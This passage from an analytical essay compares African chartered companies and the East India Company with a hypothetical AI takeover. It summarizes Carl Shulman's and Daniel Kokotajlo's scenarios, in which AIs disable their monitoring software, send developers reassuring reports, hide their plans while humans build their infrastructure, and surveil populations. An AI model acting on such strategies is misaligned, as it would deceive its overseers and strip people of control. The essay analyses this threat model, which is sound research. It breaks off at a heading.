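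This argument is about mechanisms, so it depends less on how many companies failed than on whether an AI would face the same costs and the same stronger powers. It can also be checked against history. If Phillips and Sharman are right, a private ruler should do well where taxes are plentiful and states are weak, and should lose its independence as states grow stronger. Bengal after 1757 had plentiful taxes and a crumbling empire, and its ruler was the East India Company, on which premise 5 mostly rests.

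### The East India Company as the exception

The East India Company traded for more than a century and a half before it ruled a large territory, though its directors had long wanted revenue. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava 2022), which draws on the records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, cites a letter of 1689 in which the directors told their council in Bombay that raising revenue mattered as much to them as trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India." But they could not act on this while the Mughal empire was strong. The review of *Outsourcing Empire* in the Asian Review of Books adds that the Company had avoided taking significant territory because of the cost, and took it only when the Mughals declined. Kokotajlo had this sort of disorder in mind when he briefly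 limited his thesis to times of chaos.

By then the Company already had a large business in Bengal. In 1717 the Mughal emperor gave it a license to trade there, and a decade later Bengal's exports made up 70 percent of its trade. Of the African companies, only the Royal Niger Company had a comparable business when it began to govern.

When the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, it gained some ten million taxpayers, about twice the population of England, and land tax came to provide most of its income. It spent much of this on an army made up largely of Indian soldiers, who were cheaper than Europeans and did not have to survive a five-month voyage. In 1769 Robert Clive boasted to Parliament that the Company had fifty thousand men under arms and an income of between five and six million pounds a year. Clive had an interest in making the conquest look good,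 so his figures may be too high, but no African company came close to them.

The East India Company had the tax base and the soldiers that the African companies lacked, but it was still in financial trouble within a few years. In 1767 it agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and in return Parliament dropped its claim to a share of Bengal's revenue. Within three years the Company could not pay. Srivastava attributes this to corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers. In 1772 the prime minister, Lord North, had the Company's affairs audited and offered it £1.5 million on condition that Parliament gain a say in who governed its possessions.

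The Company had borrowed from the government before without any such supervision, and the directors said they would rather refuse the money than accept the terms. They insisted above all on appointing their own officials. Since a letter and its reply took ten months, those officials could start and end a war before London knew. Parliament resolved in 1773 that the Company's territory, army and treaties belonged by right to the state. It then made Warren Hastings governor-general of Bengal, although the Company kept a majority on his council.

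Government control then grew. The India Act of 1784 set up a board of six commissioners to supervise the Company and forbade it to pursue schemes of conquest. Hastings kept fighting for a time, but by 1815 the Company had a quarter of a million soldiers and dominated the subcontinent. Parliament ended the Company's trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and after 1833 the Company no longer traded. After a large rebellion in 1857, the British government took over India in 1858.

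### Refutation or confirmation

For decades the East India Company drew enough revenue from conquered territory to pay for its own army, on a scale that no other company matched. This refutes the claim that no firm can do so. After the loan of the 1770s it governed for another 85 years, longer than the entire rule of any of the six African companies.

Even the loan is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. By Clive's figures, it equaled 25 to 30 percent of one year's revenue. If the Company made its agreed payments to the government in full for the first three years, it had paid £1.2 million, four-fifths of the loan it later requested. So some of the shortage came from those payments. A ruler with no government to pay would have avoided that expense, though it would also have had no government to ask for a loan.

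The history supports Phillips and Sharman on other points. The Company had military help in taking Bengal. Regular British troops and ships fought beside its forces in the 1750s, before it had any land revenue to pay for an army of its own. Military spending then grew with the territory. In Phillips and Sharman's account, Bengal's revenue paid for wars, the wars brought new frontiers and enemies, and the cost of defending those frontiers brought the Company back to Parliament. The VOC went through a similar cycle in Java and ended in bankruptcy.

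Above all, the Company could not keep its independence once the British state wanted control, because its directors met in London, within the state's reach. Srivastava shows that after 1757 the directors began to claim their powers as their own right, not only as a privilege from the Crown. Hastings went further and argued that the Company held its powers in the Indian city of Benares under Mughal law, regardless of what Parliament had granted. Edmund Burke, who led Hastings's impeachment, replied that Parliament had never delegated absolute power to anyone. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings, but Burke's view of sovereignty prevailed.

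For long periods the Company avoided two of the four causes of failure, the lack of a tax base and the lack of soldiers. It also had more patient capital than any African firm, but a state could still take its authority away. This supports a narrower version of the view, that a private ruler with a rich enough territory can cover its costs but will not keep control if a stronger government objects and can reach its owners and officers.

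It is less clear what would have happened without the loan. The directors' threat to refuse it may have been a bluff. But the Company paid its army largely out of Indian taxes, so its rule in Calcutta might have survived the bankruptcy of its London head office. The Dutch case is evidence only about the shareholders' claims, since the Dutch state took over the VOC's territories.

### What reviewers dispute

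Most reviewers admired *Outsourcing Empire*. Several of their complaints matter little here, such as the Connections reviewer's regret that the book has so little about the people the companies ruled, but others bear directly on the argument.

Colley sees a tension between the large claims Phillips and Sharman make for company-states and their evidence of how "puny and ephemeral" many of them were. The Asian Review of Books reports their judgment that only the English and Dutch East India companies were even remotely successful. The Royal African Company was marginal, the Dutch West India Company was failing by 1650, and Spanish soldiers wiped out some of the settlers whom the Company of Scotland sent to Panama. If most early company-states also did badly, the contrast between strong early companies and weak late ones rests on very few firms. That weakens the historical explanation, but it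 doesn't help those who argue from private conquest to AI, because it makes the East India Company an even rarer success.

Oliver Krause, a reviewer in Leipzig, objects that Phillips and Sharman treat the early companies as more sovereign than they were. He points out that the companies legally acted on behalf of European rulers, even if distance let them behave like rulers themselves. He suspects that Phillips and Sharman overrate the companies' pursuit of power, as against profit, because they worked only from other historians' books. If he is right, the view is stronger in one respect, because the early companies needed a state's authority as much as the later ones did. But Srivastava's archival work suggests that, after Bengal, the Company's directors did not see it that way.

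The book's pages on the British South Africa Company matter most for Africa but may be among its weakest. *The state we're in*, a post on the blog of the South African history project Whites Writing Whiteness, criticizes them for relying on a handful of works from the 1970s and ignoring much of the research done since. The reviewer thinks the newer work would largely support the book's general argument. Even so, the claim that the revived companies depended entirely on their governments is a generalization, and the British South Africa Company, by far the largest of them, fits it poorly.

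Colley also questions how far the conclusion applies today. Phillips and Sharman argue that states have won for good because no company can now field private aircraft carriers or armored divisions. Colley replies that a company may no longer need them. In her view, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, has the technology to "control and subvert" such weapons, and she speculates that it might be a kind of modern company-state. Phillips and Sharman regard comparisons with modern multinationals as a stretch, but Colley's speculation is the closest any of these reviewers comes to the worry about AI.

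### Whether governments gave companies the worst land

A more serious objection is that governments tended to charter companies for territories that the governments did not want to pay for. If those territories would have lost money under anyone, the companies' losses are weak evidence about private rulers.

Galbraith traces the revival of chartered companies to Britain wanting more in Africa than Parliament would pay for. A frontier war in southern Africa in 1850–53 had cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and Britain had then withdrawn from two territories there. Otto von Bismarck, who later granted charters to Germany's companies, wrote in 1868 that spending on colonies "very often exceeds the gain," as Connections quotes him.

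Galbraith also shows that a government and a shareholder might judge the same company differently. He thinks the companies of Goldie and Mackinnon, and the British firm in North Borneo, largely fulfilled the hope of expansion at minimum cost to the Treasury. Mackinnon's company lost its investors' money, but it had held a territory at little cost to the government until ministers were ready to take it.

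The clearest test would compare a company's accounts for a territory with a government's accounts for the same territory soon afterward. Without that comparison, the best evidence is that states lost money on colonies too. Portugal ran its North African possessions directly, and they constantly drained its treasury. Its Asian empire made money for almost everyone except the king. These examples suggest that poor colonies were bad investments whoever governed them, and that governments kept them because they had taxpayers elsewhere and reasons besides profit for wanting land.

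This weakens the argument from Africa considerably. A profit-seeking AI would have no reason to start with the territories that governments had passed over. If it went after something as rich as Bengal, it might never face the shortage of capital and taxes that troubled the companies in Rhodesia and Niassa. Those shortages were partly due to mismanagement, as Jameson's gifts to speculators show, but bad land made mismanagement harder to survive.

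The objection does not weaken the claim that states can take authority back, and it may even strengthen it, because rich territory attracted governments. Parliament was inquiring into Bengal's revenue within two years of the Company acquiring it, and Britain took the Niger from a solvent firm because France and Germany were competing for the region. Companies struggled to pay for poor land and had to share or give up good land.

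The Hudson's Bay Company came closest to escaping this dilemma. It claimed about a twelfth of the world's land, never sought government aid, and kept its costs down by discouraging settlers, so that by the 1860s only some 13,000 white people lived there. After the company had held its powers for two centuries, London and the Canadian colonies began to worry that the United States would move into land that a fur company could not defend. Britain bought out the company's right to rule, and the company went back to being a trading business.

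## The view that AI agents would escape the companies' limits

Much of what Phillips and Sharman describe is the expense of employing people far from home. A company had to recruit officers in Europe, ship them out, pay them enough to stay, watch them for theft and replace the ones who died. Someone who thinks an AI could hold territory can accept the whole African record and still argue that an AI would avoid most of this expense. On this view, premise 5 (that private conquerors could keep what they took without a state to support them) failed for William Mackinnon's East Africa company for reasons that would not apply to an AI.

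This reply draws mostly on a long interview that Carl Shulman gave Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, which Patel published in two parts. Shulman was then advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He was not discussing Africa, and he had in mind AI systems able to do the jobs of skilled people. No system at the time could do the full range of those jobs.

### Staff that can be copied

Copying software costs almost nothing. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman told Patel that if an AI can substitute for a human worker, anyone with twice as many computers can run two instances of it on two different jobs. Training the AI may be enormously expensive, but each further copy needs only compute, meaning the chips and the time on them. A chartered company's hundredth officer, by contrast, took as long to learn the country as its first, and the company lost what it had spent on him if he resigned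 or died.

Shulman's upper case started from the tens of millions of advanced GPUs, the processors that run AI, that chip factories were then producing every year. He imagined each one running software that learned as efficiently as a person and had no major weaknesses. It would work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a human employee, and he thought it might do the work of 40 or more existing staff. A research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. He expected weaker systems to come first and thought it might take thousands of them to equal one human worker. So the price of a copied worker depends heavily on how good the software is, and copying a mediocre employee could cost more than employing one.

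Copies of an AI agent also do not catch fever, so their owner would not lose most of them within a year, as the Royal African Company did with its recruits. New copies arrive over a network in minutes.

Mutiny is harder to rule out. Copies of one model begin with the same goals, so they should be less inclined than Robert Clive or Leander Starr Jameson to run private schemes. But if training has left those goals slightly wrong, every copy has the same fault, and the entire staff could mutiny at once. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel that a takeover might start with AI systems breaking into the computers they run on and disabling the software that monitors them, while their developers go on receiving reassuring reports. He also expected some AIs to want to move early, before a newer generation replaced them, so the mutineers might disagree about when to act. Copying therefore solves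 the problem of disloyal staff for an agent that works for itself and whose copies stay loyal to one another, but it gives much less assurance to an owner who wants the proceeds.

Copies of an AI agent would not demand dividends, but that advantage would have helped the African companies little. The British South Africa Company paid no dividends while it ruled, and its shareholders' subscriptions helped to cover its losses. An agent without shareholders would lack that source of capital.

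### Earnings that buy more workers

An AI that earns more than its compute costs can spend the surplus on more compute, run more copies and earn more again. Shulman worked out this loop for research rather than trade. He cited an economics paper covering a period in which the computing operations a dollar could buy rose about a million-fold, while the labor needed to keep up that progress rose 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computing power from slightly more than four doublings of research effort, or between four and five for each one. If AIs did the research instead of people, every doubling of computing power would roughly double the number of researchers. One doubling in four or five would offset the growing difficulty of the work, and the rest would make the next round faster.

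The commercial version of the argument is simpler. Suppose a copy of an AI agent costs £1 a year to run and earns £1.50. If the agent spends everything it earns on compute for more copies, their number grows by half each year, and after ten years it has nearly 58 for each one it started with. No chartered company in Africa could have hired and trained people that fast, even if it had the money.

But reinvestment lets an agent grow only if it already earns more than it spends. An agent that earned 44 pence for each pound it spent, as the East Africa company did in 1892, could afford 44 percent of its copies the next year and about 8 percent after three years. The profit margin may also shrink as the agent makes more copies, because they compete for the same customers and push down prices. Shulman conceded a related point about research, that any other input the process needs will eventually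 become a bottleneck.

The East Africa company's search for money shows how much a profitable business elsewhere would have helped it. *The fall of the Imperial British East Africa Company, 1890–3* (Munro, 2023) recounts that the public responded poorly when the company issued shares in August and September 1889, and its telegraph lines, harbor works and roads needed several years before they could generate much trade to tax. Papers from 1892 in the archive of SOAS, a London university, show the company looking for a loan of £200,000 to cover five years. It thought growing revenue would pay the interest of £8,000 to £10,000 a year (4 to 5 percent), but it lacked collateral and hoped the Sultan of Zanzibar would pledge his customs duties. According to the National Archives, its German rival had strenuous government support, while the principles of British colonial administration ruled out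 similar help. George Goldie could pay for the lean years on the Niger out of an established river trade. An AI with a profitable business could do the same, and with faster growth it might have more to spend.

### Surveillance and the need for subjects

Rebellions were among the most expensive events the African companies faced, and governments supplied the troops who put them down. Patel raised the general difficulty of defeating insurgents with Shulman, noting that the Taliban and the Vietcong outlasted the United States despite having old weapons and poor societies behind them.

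Shulman answered that American technology in both wars was good enough to destroy any fixed position, but that it could not suppress local violence between individuals under the ethical, legal and reputational constraints on the occupying army. He thought AI would be overwhelmingly strong at this, and said that "insurgency is not the way to avoid an AI takeover." Watching a population means going through huge amounts of audio and video to see what particular people are doing, and abundant cognitive labor would make that easy. Billions of smartphones already carry enough cameras and microphones to monitor every living person. He also mentioned a scenario from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which people must carry a device that an AI can use to kill them remotely, so that any rebellion would be fatal as soon as it began. Satellites and other sensors would find anyone without one.

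If he is right, a ruler could replace most of a garrison with software and a small force that acts on what the software finds. This would remove much of the expense that ruined the Dutch East India Company and drove its English counterpart back to Parliament for help. But Shulman was describing an AI that already controlled the sky and to which the government had already surrendered. Surveillance lowers the cost of keeping such a position but does little to explain how an AI would gain it. Something physical, such as a drone or a policeman, must also reach the rebel once the software has located him.

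A second saving would come from not needing the conquered people. Patel raised this with Shulman, thinking Shulman himself had made the point. Patel argued that colonizers do not usually kill everyone because much of a region's value to them lies in its population, but that an AI that wanted to dominate another civilization might not be under the same restraint. The African companies did depend on their subjects. The Mozambique Company relied on forced labor, the Niassa Company ended up living off the hut tax, and Rhodes wanted Ndebele men for the mines. A ruler that lives off its subjects has to govern them, which takes tax collectors, courts and police. A ruler that wanted only land, minerals and electricity could do without these and avoid an administrative deficit, and it would very possibly have no living subjects.

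Shulman began his reply with "That depends" and talked about rivalry, without directly addressing the point about labor. A lion that attacks a neighbor risks dying to remove one competitor among many, and AI factions that could not coordinate might likewise gain little from fighting. He was more frightened that the threat of mutual destruction might not deter an AI. Developers constantly create and destroy instances of a model during training, so the goals that survive training may put little weight on the survival of any single copy. A group of AIs might then accept a war that killed most humans and most of its own copies, if some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy.

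He called that equipment "a very extreme technological demand." With present technology it would have to be very large, because semiconductor factories alone depend on huge supply chains. To manage with less, the AIs would first have to invent new technology. Until they had the equipment, killing the population would mean losing the people who make the chips and keep the power on. So the contrast with human colonizers applies only to an AI that has already automated its industry. Before then, it needs human labor about as badly as Rhodes did, although it could pay its workers. Shulman thought an AI could hire people over the internet with money it had earned or stolen, but that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation-scale army.

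### Cheaper staff and the accounts for 1892

The East Africa company's figures allow a rough test of how far cheaper staff would have helped a real ruler. In 1892 it spent £80,000 and took in £35,000, so with the same income it had to cut spending by 56 percent to break even. Cheaper staff alone would have achieved this only if the staff's share of spending, multiplied by the fall in their cost, reached 56 percent. If staff took up 80 percent of spending, for example, halving their cost would have cut the total by only 40 percent.

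| Staff share of spending | Fall in staff cost needed | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 63% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 70% | 3.4 |
| 70% | 80% | 5.1 |
| 60% | 94% | 16 |
| 56% | 100% | Free |
| 50% | Impossible | Still £5,000 short with free staff |

A company that spent 80 percent of its money on staff would have broken even with workers who cost a little under a third as much, and Shulman's copies could be far cheaper than that. But the break-even cost falls steeply as the staff share shrinks, and a company that spent less than 56 percent on staff would have lost money even if its workers had been free.

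The share of the company's spending that went on staff is unknown, but its rent limits how large that share could have been. The company leased the coast from the Sultan for £11,000 a year, according to a debate on 13 June 1895 reported in Hansard, the record of Parliament's proceedings. If the rent was the same in 1892, it took 14 percent of spending, and no saving on staff could reduce it. Even if the company spent everything else on staff, staff would have had to become nearly three times cheaper.

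The company had also estimated in August 1891 that administration would cost £40,000 a year, half of what it spent in 1892. If all of that £40,000 had been pay and AI agents had done the work for nothing, the other £40,000 would still have exceeded the company's income by £5,000. The calculation is unreliable because the estimate came a year earlier and the other half of the spending must have included some wages too. Still, free administrators might not have been enough to balance the company's budget.

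### The price of carrying a ton

The largest obstacle in East Africa may have been the distance between the coast and Uganda. In November 1891 Mackinnon wrote to Captain Frederick Lugard, who commanded the company's men there, that he could spend only £30,000 to £40,000 and that the company needed transport between the lake and the coast. Porters carried goods inland on their heads and backs. Each carried 60 to 80 pounds and took about four and a half months to walk the distance the railway later covered, according to Carnegie Museum of Natural History's *Uganda Railway*. Moving one ton therefore took 28 to 37 porters a combined ten to fourteen years of walking.

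Chest of Books' *British East Africa Part 4* gives the price of transport as £60 a ton and calls it prohibitive. At that rate, the company's income for 1892 would have paid to move fewer than 600 tons. Munro doubts that trade carried by porters over the roughly 800 miles between Mombasa and the upper Nile could have been profitable. The company had a steamer built for Lake Victoria, but it lay in pieces at Mombasa for years.

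Porters were labor, but copying software does not produce more porters. Suppose, for illustration, that transport took 40 percent of the company's spending, or £32,000. To break even, the company would then have to cut its other spending from £48,000 to £3,000, or by 94 percent. If a railway cut the transport bill by nine-tenths, the company would have to cut that other spending by only about a third. On these assumptions, the railway would help more than almost free clerks and officers would.

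Politicians of the time reached much the same conclusion. In the 1895 debate an opposition speaker reminded the Chancellor of the Exchequer that he had once called a railway the only way to administer Uganda cheaply. The Chancellor had also said that nobody could build the line without forced labor, and he told the House he had not changed his mind. The government built the railway anyway, and in 1905–06 the line earned £56,000 more than its working expenses. Better planning might have made it cheaper, but workers would still have had to lay the track, and the East Africa company never had the money to begin.

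After the company left, a government with taxpayers at home did no better on much the same land, which suggests that the territory itself was a large part of the trouble. Hansard (1902) prints the Foreign Office's accounts for the protectorates that replaced company rule. In British East Africa, revenue of £39,191 covered 27 percent of spending in 1896–97, a worse ratio than the company's in 1892. By 1901–02, when the railway was nearly or just finished, revenue covered 46 percent. In Uganda, it covered 12 percent of spending in 1894–95 and 23 percent seven years later. The comparison is loose, because the company's territory had different boundaries and its 1892 spending probably included the occupation of Uganda.

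Cheap labor mainly reduces spending, which matters for the view that AI would escape the companies' limits. It could also raise income if it produced something worth taxing. But Munro shows that most of the established ivory trade left through ports in the German sphere, so the company could not have collected duty on it by adding clerks at Mombasa.

Robots would reduce the cost of ruling more than software would. Machines that could carry loads, lay track and guard a post would make nearly all of a ruler's labor, physical as well as clerical, cheap to copy. The ruler would still have to pay for rent, fuel, materials and the robots themselves, since each robot has to be built, whereas another copy of a model needs only a chip to run on. Shulman thought robots could multiply very quickly once AIs ran the factories. In his main scenario, people build those factories themselves because rival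 states fear falling behind, so the people about to lose control pay for the transition.

### What cheap labor leaves in place

An AI's ability to copy itself would remove only one of the troubles that brought down the African companies, the shortage of trained people. A capable AI would have as many accountants, engineers, interpreters and intelligence officers as it had compute to run. Porters, track-layers and soldiers would be as scarce as before until robots could do their work.

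An agent with a surplus would need less outside capital, because it could cover lean years itself and expand without waiting for investors. It would still need starting capital and a profitable business, and it might have less to offer a lender than Mackinnon did. Cheaper administration would also help a ruler with a poor tax base, who would need to collect less, and an agent that earned its money elsewhere might not tax anyone.

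Neither kind of saving removes a stronger state's authority over a company. In its 1894 report, the East Africa company complained that it had agreed to pay the Sultan a fixed sum in return for customs duties, and that he had then, on British advice, stopped it from collecting the most lucrative ones. The Spectator reported that the company considered itself swindled. A year earlier, the company had asked for permission to spend the revenue from its own territory on governing that territory. It would have needed that permission even if its staff had worked for free.

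The telegraph made matters worse for the company. The Spectator's 1893 article *The British East Africa Company* argued that government by a joint-stock company was just possible before the telegraph, when a crisis was over before London could answer a letter, but that by then nobody at Mombasa would take the slightest step without wiring home first. Distance had protected the East India Company's officials from their own government as well as from their directors. AI agents that work over networks can communicate quickly, but this exposes them to some of the same outside control, since whoever controls the machines at the other end can switch them off.

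Shulman concedes a version of this. The large server farms on which advanced AIs would run are few and easy to identify, and someone could physically destroy them. Chips are hard to hide in the quantities a big model needs. His example was a model whose weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, take up 80 terabytes. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 to 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so running one such model would take between 500 and 1,000 of them. A hard disk can store the weights cheaply but cannot run the model. Shulman thought AIs could get around some of this by distilling large models into smaller ones that keep many of the capabilities, and later by designing their own chips. He still thought that "the most vulnerable phases are going to be the earliest." The same holds for the global supply chains that make the chips and keep them running.

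He concluded from this that an AI planning a takeover would have reason to keep its plan secret early on and let people go on building its infrastructure in the belief that all was well. If that worked, the supply chain would offer little protection, because it would already be supplying the AI. He thought the supply chain was mainly useful before then, because governments have a chance to regulate AI developers while those developers still depend on a few factories and data centers.

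## The view that conquest lasted even where the companies failed

The East Africa company gave up in 1895, but the people it had claimed to govern did not get their independence back. Britain declared a protectorate over them on 1 July of that year, and Kenya became independent only in December 1963.

A third view of the African record therefore looks at whether the conquered regained power, rather than whether the company failed. People who worry about AI takeover worry about losing power, and someone who has lost power gains nothing from the conqueror's bankruptcy if another ruler takes its place. On this view, Premise 5 of the argument from private conquest, that private actors who seized territory could also keep it, is stronger than the argument needs. It is enough that the conquered cannot take the territory back, even if the conqueror loses it to someone else.

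### What the governments inherited

In East Africa the British government took over the company's men along with its land. Old Africa's *From Company to Colony* calls the officials "a motley lot". They included James Martin, an illiterate Maltese sailor, and the one-armed Eric Smith, who helped build a fort a few miles from where Nairobi now stands. In August 1895 the government approved a force of 900 soldiers, a third of them Punjabis. According to *King’s African Rifles 1873-1895*, this force grew out of the company's garrison at Fort Jesus in Mombasa. In 1902 it became a battalion of the King's African Rifles, which combined Britain's troops in East and Central Africa.

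The evidence for the Niger is fuller. *Renting out the Empire* (Ingimundarson, 2022) traces what became of the Royal Niger Company's private army, the largest British force on the river. In 1897 the army defeated the emirates of Bida and Ilorin and burned both capitals. Goldie's peace terms split the emirates from the Sokoto Caliphate, the large Muslim state they belonged to, and put them under the company's protection.

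Britain was by then raising its own army for the region under Frederick Lugard, who had commanded the East Africa company's men in Uganda. Lugard had no recruiting parties yet, so the company's recruiters found most of his soldiers. The recruits signed company enlistment forms on which someone had crossed out "Royal Niger Company" and penciled in "Her Majesty the Queen". When the company disbanded its army in November 1899, it discharged none of the men. Some filled up Lugard's two northern battalions, and 450 joined the new regiment for the south. William Wallace, the company's senior official on the river, became Lugard's deputy despite having shot an unarmed man in 1888, for which he was never punished.

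On 1 January 1900 the Union Jack replaced the company's flag at Lokoja, cheered by soldiers, many of them still in company uniform. Lugard then advanced against Sokoto, and the government finished a conquest that the company had only begun.

In German East Africa, the soldiers Wissmann had brought to save the company became the colony's standing army in 1891. Carl Peters, the company's founder, became an imperial commissioner near Mount Kilimanjaro and later lost his post over hangings he had ordered there. Germany lost the colony in the First World War, but its people remained under colonial rule because Britain took over most of the territory and Belgium much of the rest.

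In Southern Rhodesia, by contrast, a small minority of white settlers took over government from the company in 1923. They kept the name "British South Africa Police" for the force the company had raised, and in 1965 declared independence from Britain rather than accept majority rule. Black Zimbabweans won majority rule in 1980, after a long war.

| Company | End of its rule | Next rulers | Independence under majority rule | Years between |
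|---|---|---|---|---|
| German East Africa | 1891 | Germany, then mainly Britain | Tanganyika, 1961 | 71 |
| Imperial British East Africa | 1895 | Britain | Kenya, 1963 | 68 |
| Royal Niger | 1900 | Britain | Nigeria, 1960 | 61 |
| British South Africa (south) | 1923 | White settlers | Zimbabwe, 1980 | 57 |
| British South Africa (north) | 1924 | Britain | Zambia, 1964 | 41 |
| Niassa | 1929 | Portugal | Mozambique, 1975 | 46 |
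| Mozambique | 1942 | Portugal | Mozambique, 1975 | 33 |

These companies stopped governing up to 51 years apart, but all the territories became independent within twenty years of one another. The date a company failed is therefore almost no help in predicting when the people it had ruled became free. Independence also did not restore what the companies had taken, since the new states kept the colonial borders and the old kingdoms inside them did not regain sovereignty.

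### "Still game over"

Kokotajlo has made the AI version of this argument, though about colonialism in general and not about chartered companies. In a forum discussion of how skills and knowledge build up over generations, another commenter asked how good communications would have to be for anyone to control the whole world. Kokotajlo guessed that communications were not the main constraint, because European empires had kept colonies around the globe when no message traveled faster than a sailing ship.

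The commenter replied that this had worked because a king and his governor in India had grown up with much the same ideas. A ruler with subordinates from another culture might write to them that morale needed improving and learn months later that they had put heads on poles at the city gate. The subordinates might also sell the ruler's best technology to the ruler's enemies or go to war with one another.

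Kokotajlo agreed that governing would be like this. He expected an AI to find its human proxies and lesser AIs frustrating, because they would misunderstand its orders and occasionally rebel, although he thought it would solve these problems over time. He wrote that kings had also often struggled to control their governors, but that for the conquered peoples "it was still game over."

The commenter then asked what "game over" meant, arguing that the phrase was too strong for what colonized peoples had suffered, since it hardly describes the world today, and that history could not be evidence for an outcome worse than any past conquest. Kokotajlo answered that relative loss of influence is what matters. An event that makes people ten times less likely to achieve a given improvement in the world is one to plan around, even if the AIs responsible never had firm control or later lose it to other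 AIs. He conceded that how badly things would go afterward is mostly without precedent. The Aztecs' conquerors were at least human, and he expects AIs' values to differ from ours more than colonizers' values differed from those of the people they colonized.

He answers that colonial history is good evidence of how people lose control and whether they get it back, but little evidence of how AI rulers would treat them. This distinction is fair, but it means the worst part of the forecast rests on a view about AI values that colonial history cannot confirm.

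The idea comes from Kokotajlo's October 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which argued that the date to plan for is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point might come years before an AI governs anything. In one of his examples, a developer keeps a superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals will soon release their own. In another, AIs that are good only at persuasion have made politics so tribal that warnings have no effect. A critic objected that people lose influence gradually, so a single date is only an approximation, and that the post treats the gradual loss as an afterthought.

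That standard suits someone choosing a career, the decision Kokotajlo wrote the post to inform. It also fits an individual life well enough: a Kenyan aged 20 when the protectorate began would have been 88 at independence. But the colonial cases support only the claim of "game over" for one generation, not the stronger claim of permanent loss.

### From failed companies to failed AIs

Suppose an AI agent seizes data centers, money and a government's communications, then fails because it runs out of funds or its copies come into conflict. A second AI, or a small group of people with access to the same systems, might take over what it had seized. Most humans would then be powerless even though the first AI had failed. The outcome would still be an AI takeover if the successor were an AI, and nearly as bad for most people if it were a small human group.

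If one powerful AI failed, others might be ready to replace it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. Roughly ten minds would decide almost everything, and nobody yet knows how to specify the values they would have. He was talking about the concentration of power, not succession, but the remaining AIs would already have the skills and equipment to take over.

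Whether another AI could hold what the first one took depends on why the first one failed. If internal conflict or a bad strategy caused the failure, a rival might do better. If the first AI failed because no AI could yet keep chip factories running without human cooperation, each successor would have the same problem. Britain could hold East Africa at a loss because taxpayers at home made up the difference. A successor AI would need comparable support from outside what it had inherited. The third view is therefore not entirely separate from the dispute over what resources rule requires, because a conquest lasts only if someone can supply them.

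### Who the heir would be

The more serious reply is that the states that took over from the companies in Africa were strong and had backed them from the beginning. Ingimundarson finds that the British government wanted to expand on the Niger before it chartered the company, and that it granted the charter mainly because it was unwilling to spend £3,750 a year on administration. When British and French diplomats negotiated over the upper river, the British argued that the company represented their government, so its treaties were British treaties. The French insinuated that the company was only a business and that its treaties were invalid.

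The company had also built very little government. It policed trade on the river and mostly left inland rulers alone unless they threatened its monopoly. The state therefore built most of the colonial government that lasted until 1960. Britain or France might well have conquered the region without any company.

Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, is a useful comparison because the power that defeated it did not stay at first. A British army defeated the kingdom in the 1870s, then withdrew because the government did not want to occupy land so far from the coast. Ashanti remained outside Britain's sphere until attitudes in London changed, and Britain annexed it in 1900. The kingdom lost its independence only when a stronger power wanted to stay.

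The state that took over from the failed company in 1895 was on the conqueror's side, but if an AI acted on its own, governments would be among the conquered. If they shut down a failed AI and regained what it had seized, people would be recovering their own institutions. If elected governments ended up back in charge, the episode would not count as an AI takeover, however much damage it had done.

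An AI with human backers more closely resembles the African companies. A government might let a developer's agents take control of a rival country's networks, then step in when the developer ran into trouble. The rival's citizens would be in much the same position as the people of Bida. This is a serious danger, but humans would hold power at the end, and the worry would be conquest by a state that uses AI.

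Southern Rhodesia is the best evidence for the third view, since a small group inherited what a company had taken and shut out the majority for two generations. Even there, the settlers began with a constitution and legal recognition from Britain. An AI venture could produce a similar outcome if, before failing, it had broken a country's courts, army and elections, leaving whoever held its passwords as the strongest faction. The outcome would depend more on how much of the old government remained than on how long the AI had lasted.

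The third view is therefore right that a conqueror's failure does not always free the conquered. It does not show that a failed AI would leave humans without power, because that would require a successor that is not answerable to them and is stronger than whatever governments survive. The African evidence shows what happens when such a successor exists, but gives no reason to expect one when every state opposed the conqueror.

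### Lasting harm and lasting rule

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, has argued that conquest may greatly reduce people's power while reducing their welfare very little in the short term. His example is that Britain conquered India with relatively little effect on most Indians' welfare, which is hard to accept without qualification. A famine killed millions in Bengal around 1770, about five years after the East India Company gained the right to collect taxes there, and historians still argue over how much the Company was to blame.

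The Niger is a better example. In 1897, villages along the river raised white flags to side with the company against Bida and Ilorin, and a Lagos newspaper editor welcomed the campaign because Ilorin raided the Yoruba country for slaves. Some of these people may have been safer afterward, although they had exchanged one ruler they could not remove for another. At Ilorin itself, the company's troops killed at least 200 cavalrymen and hundreds of foot soldiers in two days, then looted the burning town. The company's bankruptcy would not have undone those deaths, even if nobody had replaced it.

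An AI that tried and failed to take power could likewise do irreversible harm, for instance by wrecking power grids before governments defeated it. People might also live comfortably under an AI they could not remove. Only the second case is an AI takeover, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention has reason to consider both.

How the colonized regained power also matters for AI. The Niger company could not run its steamers and trading stations without African clerks, engineers and agents, many of them educated in mission schools. Ingimundarson argues that their descendants became Nigeria's leading class at independence. This is too strong for the north, where the most powerful politician, Ahmadu Bello, came from Sokoto's old ruling family. But both groups survived as groups because the colonizers needed local people to staff their offices or govern on their behalf. An AI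 whose copies did this work would not need local people, who would then have fewer positions from which to win power back.

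## Whether an agent that seeks profit would choose to govern

All three views of the African record assume that a profit-seeking agent would want to govern, which isn't obvious. Shareholders want income, and governing a country is an unusual and often expensive way to get it. If the companies governed only because they had to, a profit-seeking AI might prefer to trade with people and leave the courts and police to someone else. The British South Africa Company provides the best evidence on this, because records survive of what its investors and directors thought about governing.

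### What the shareholders wanted

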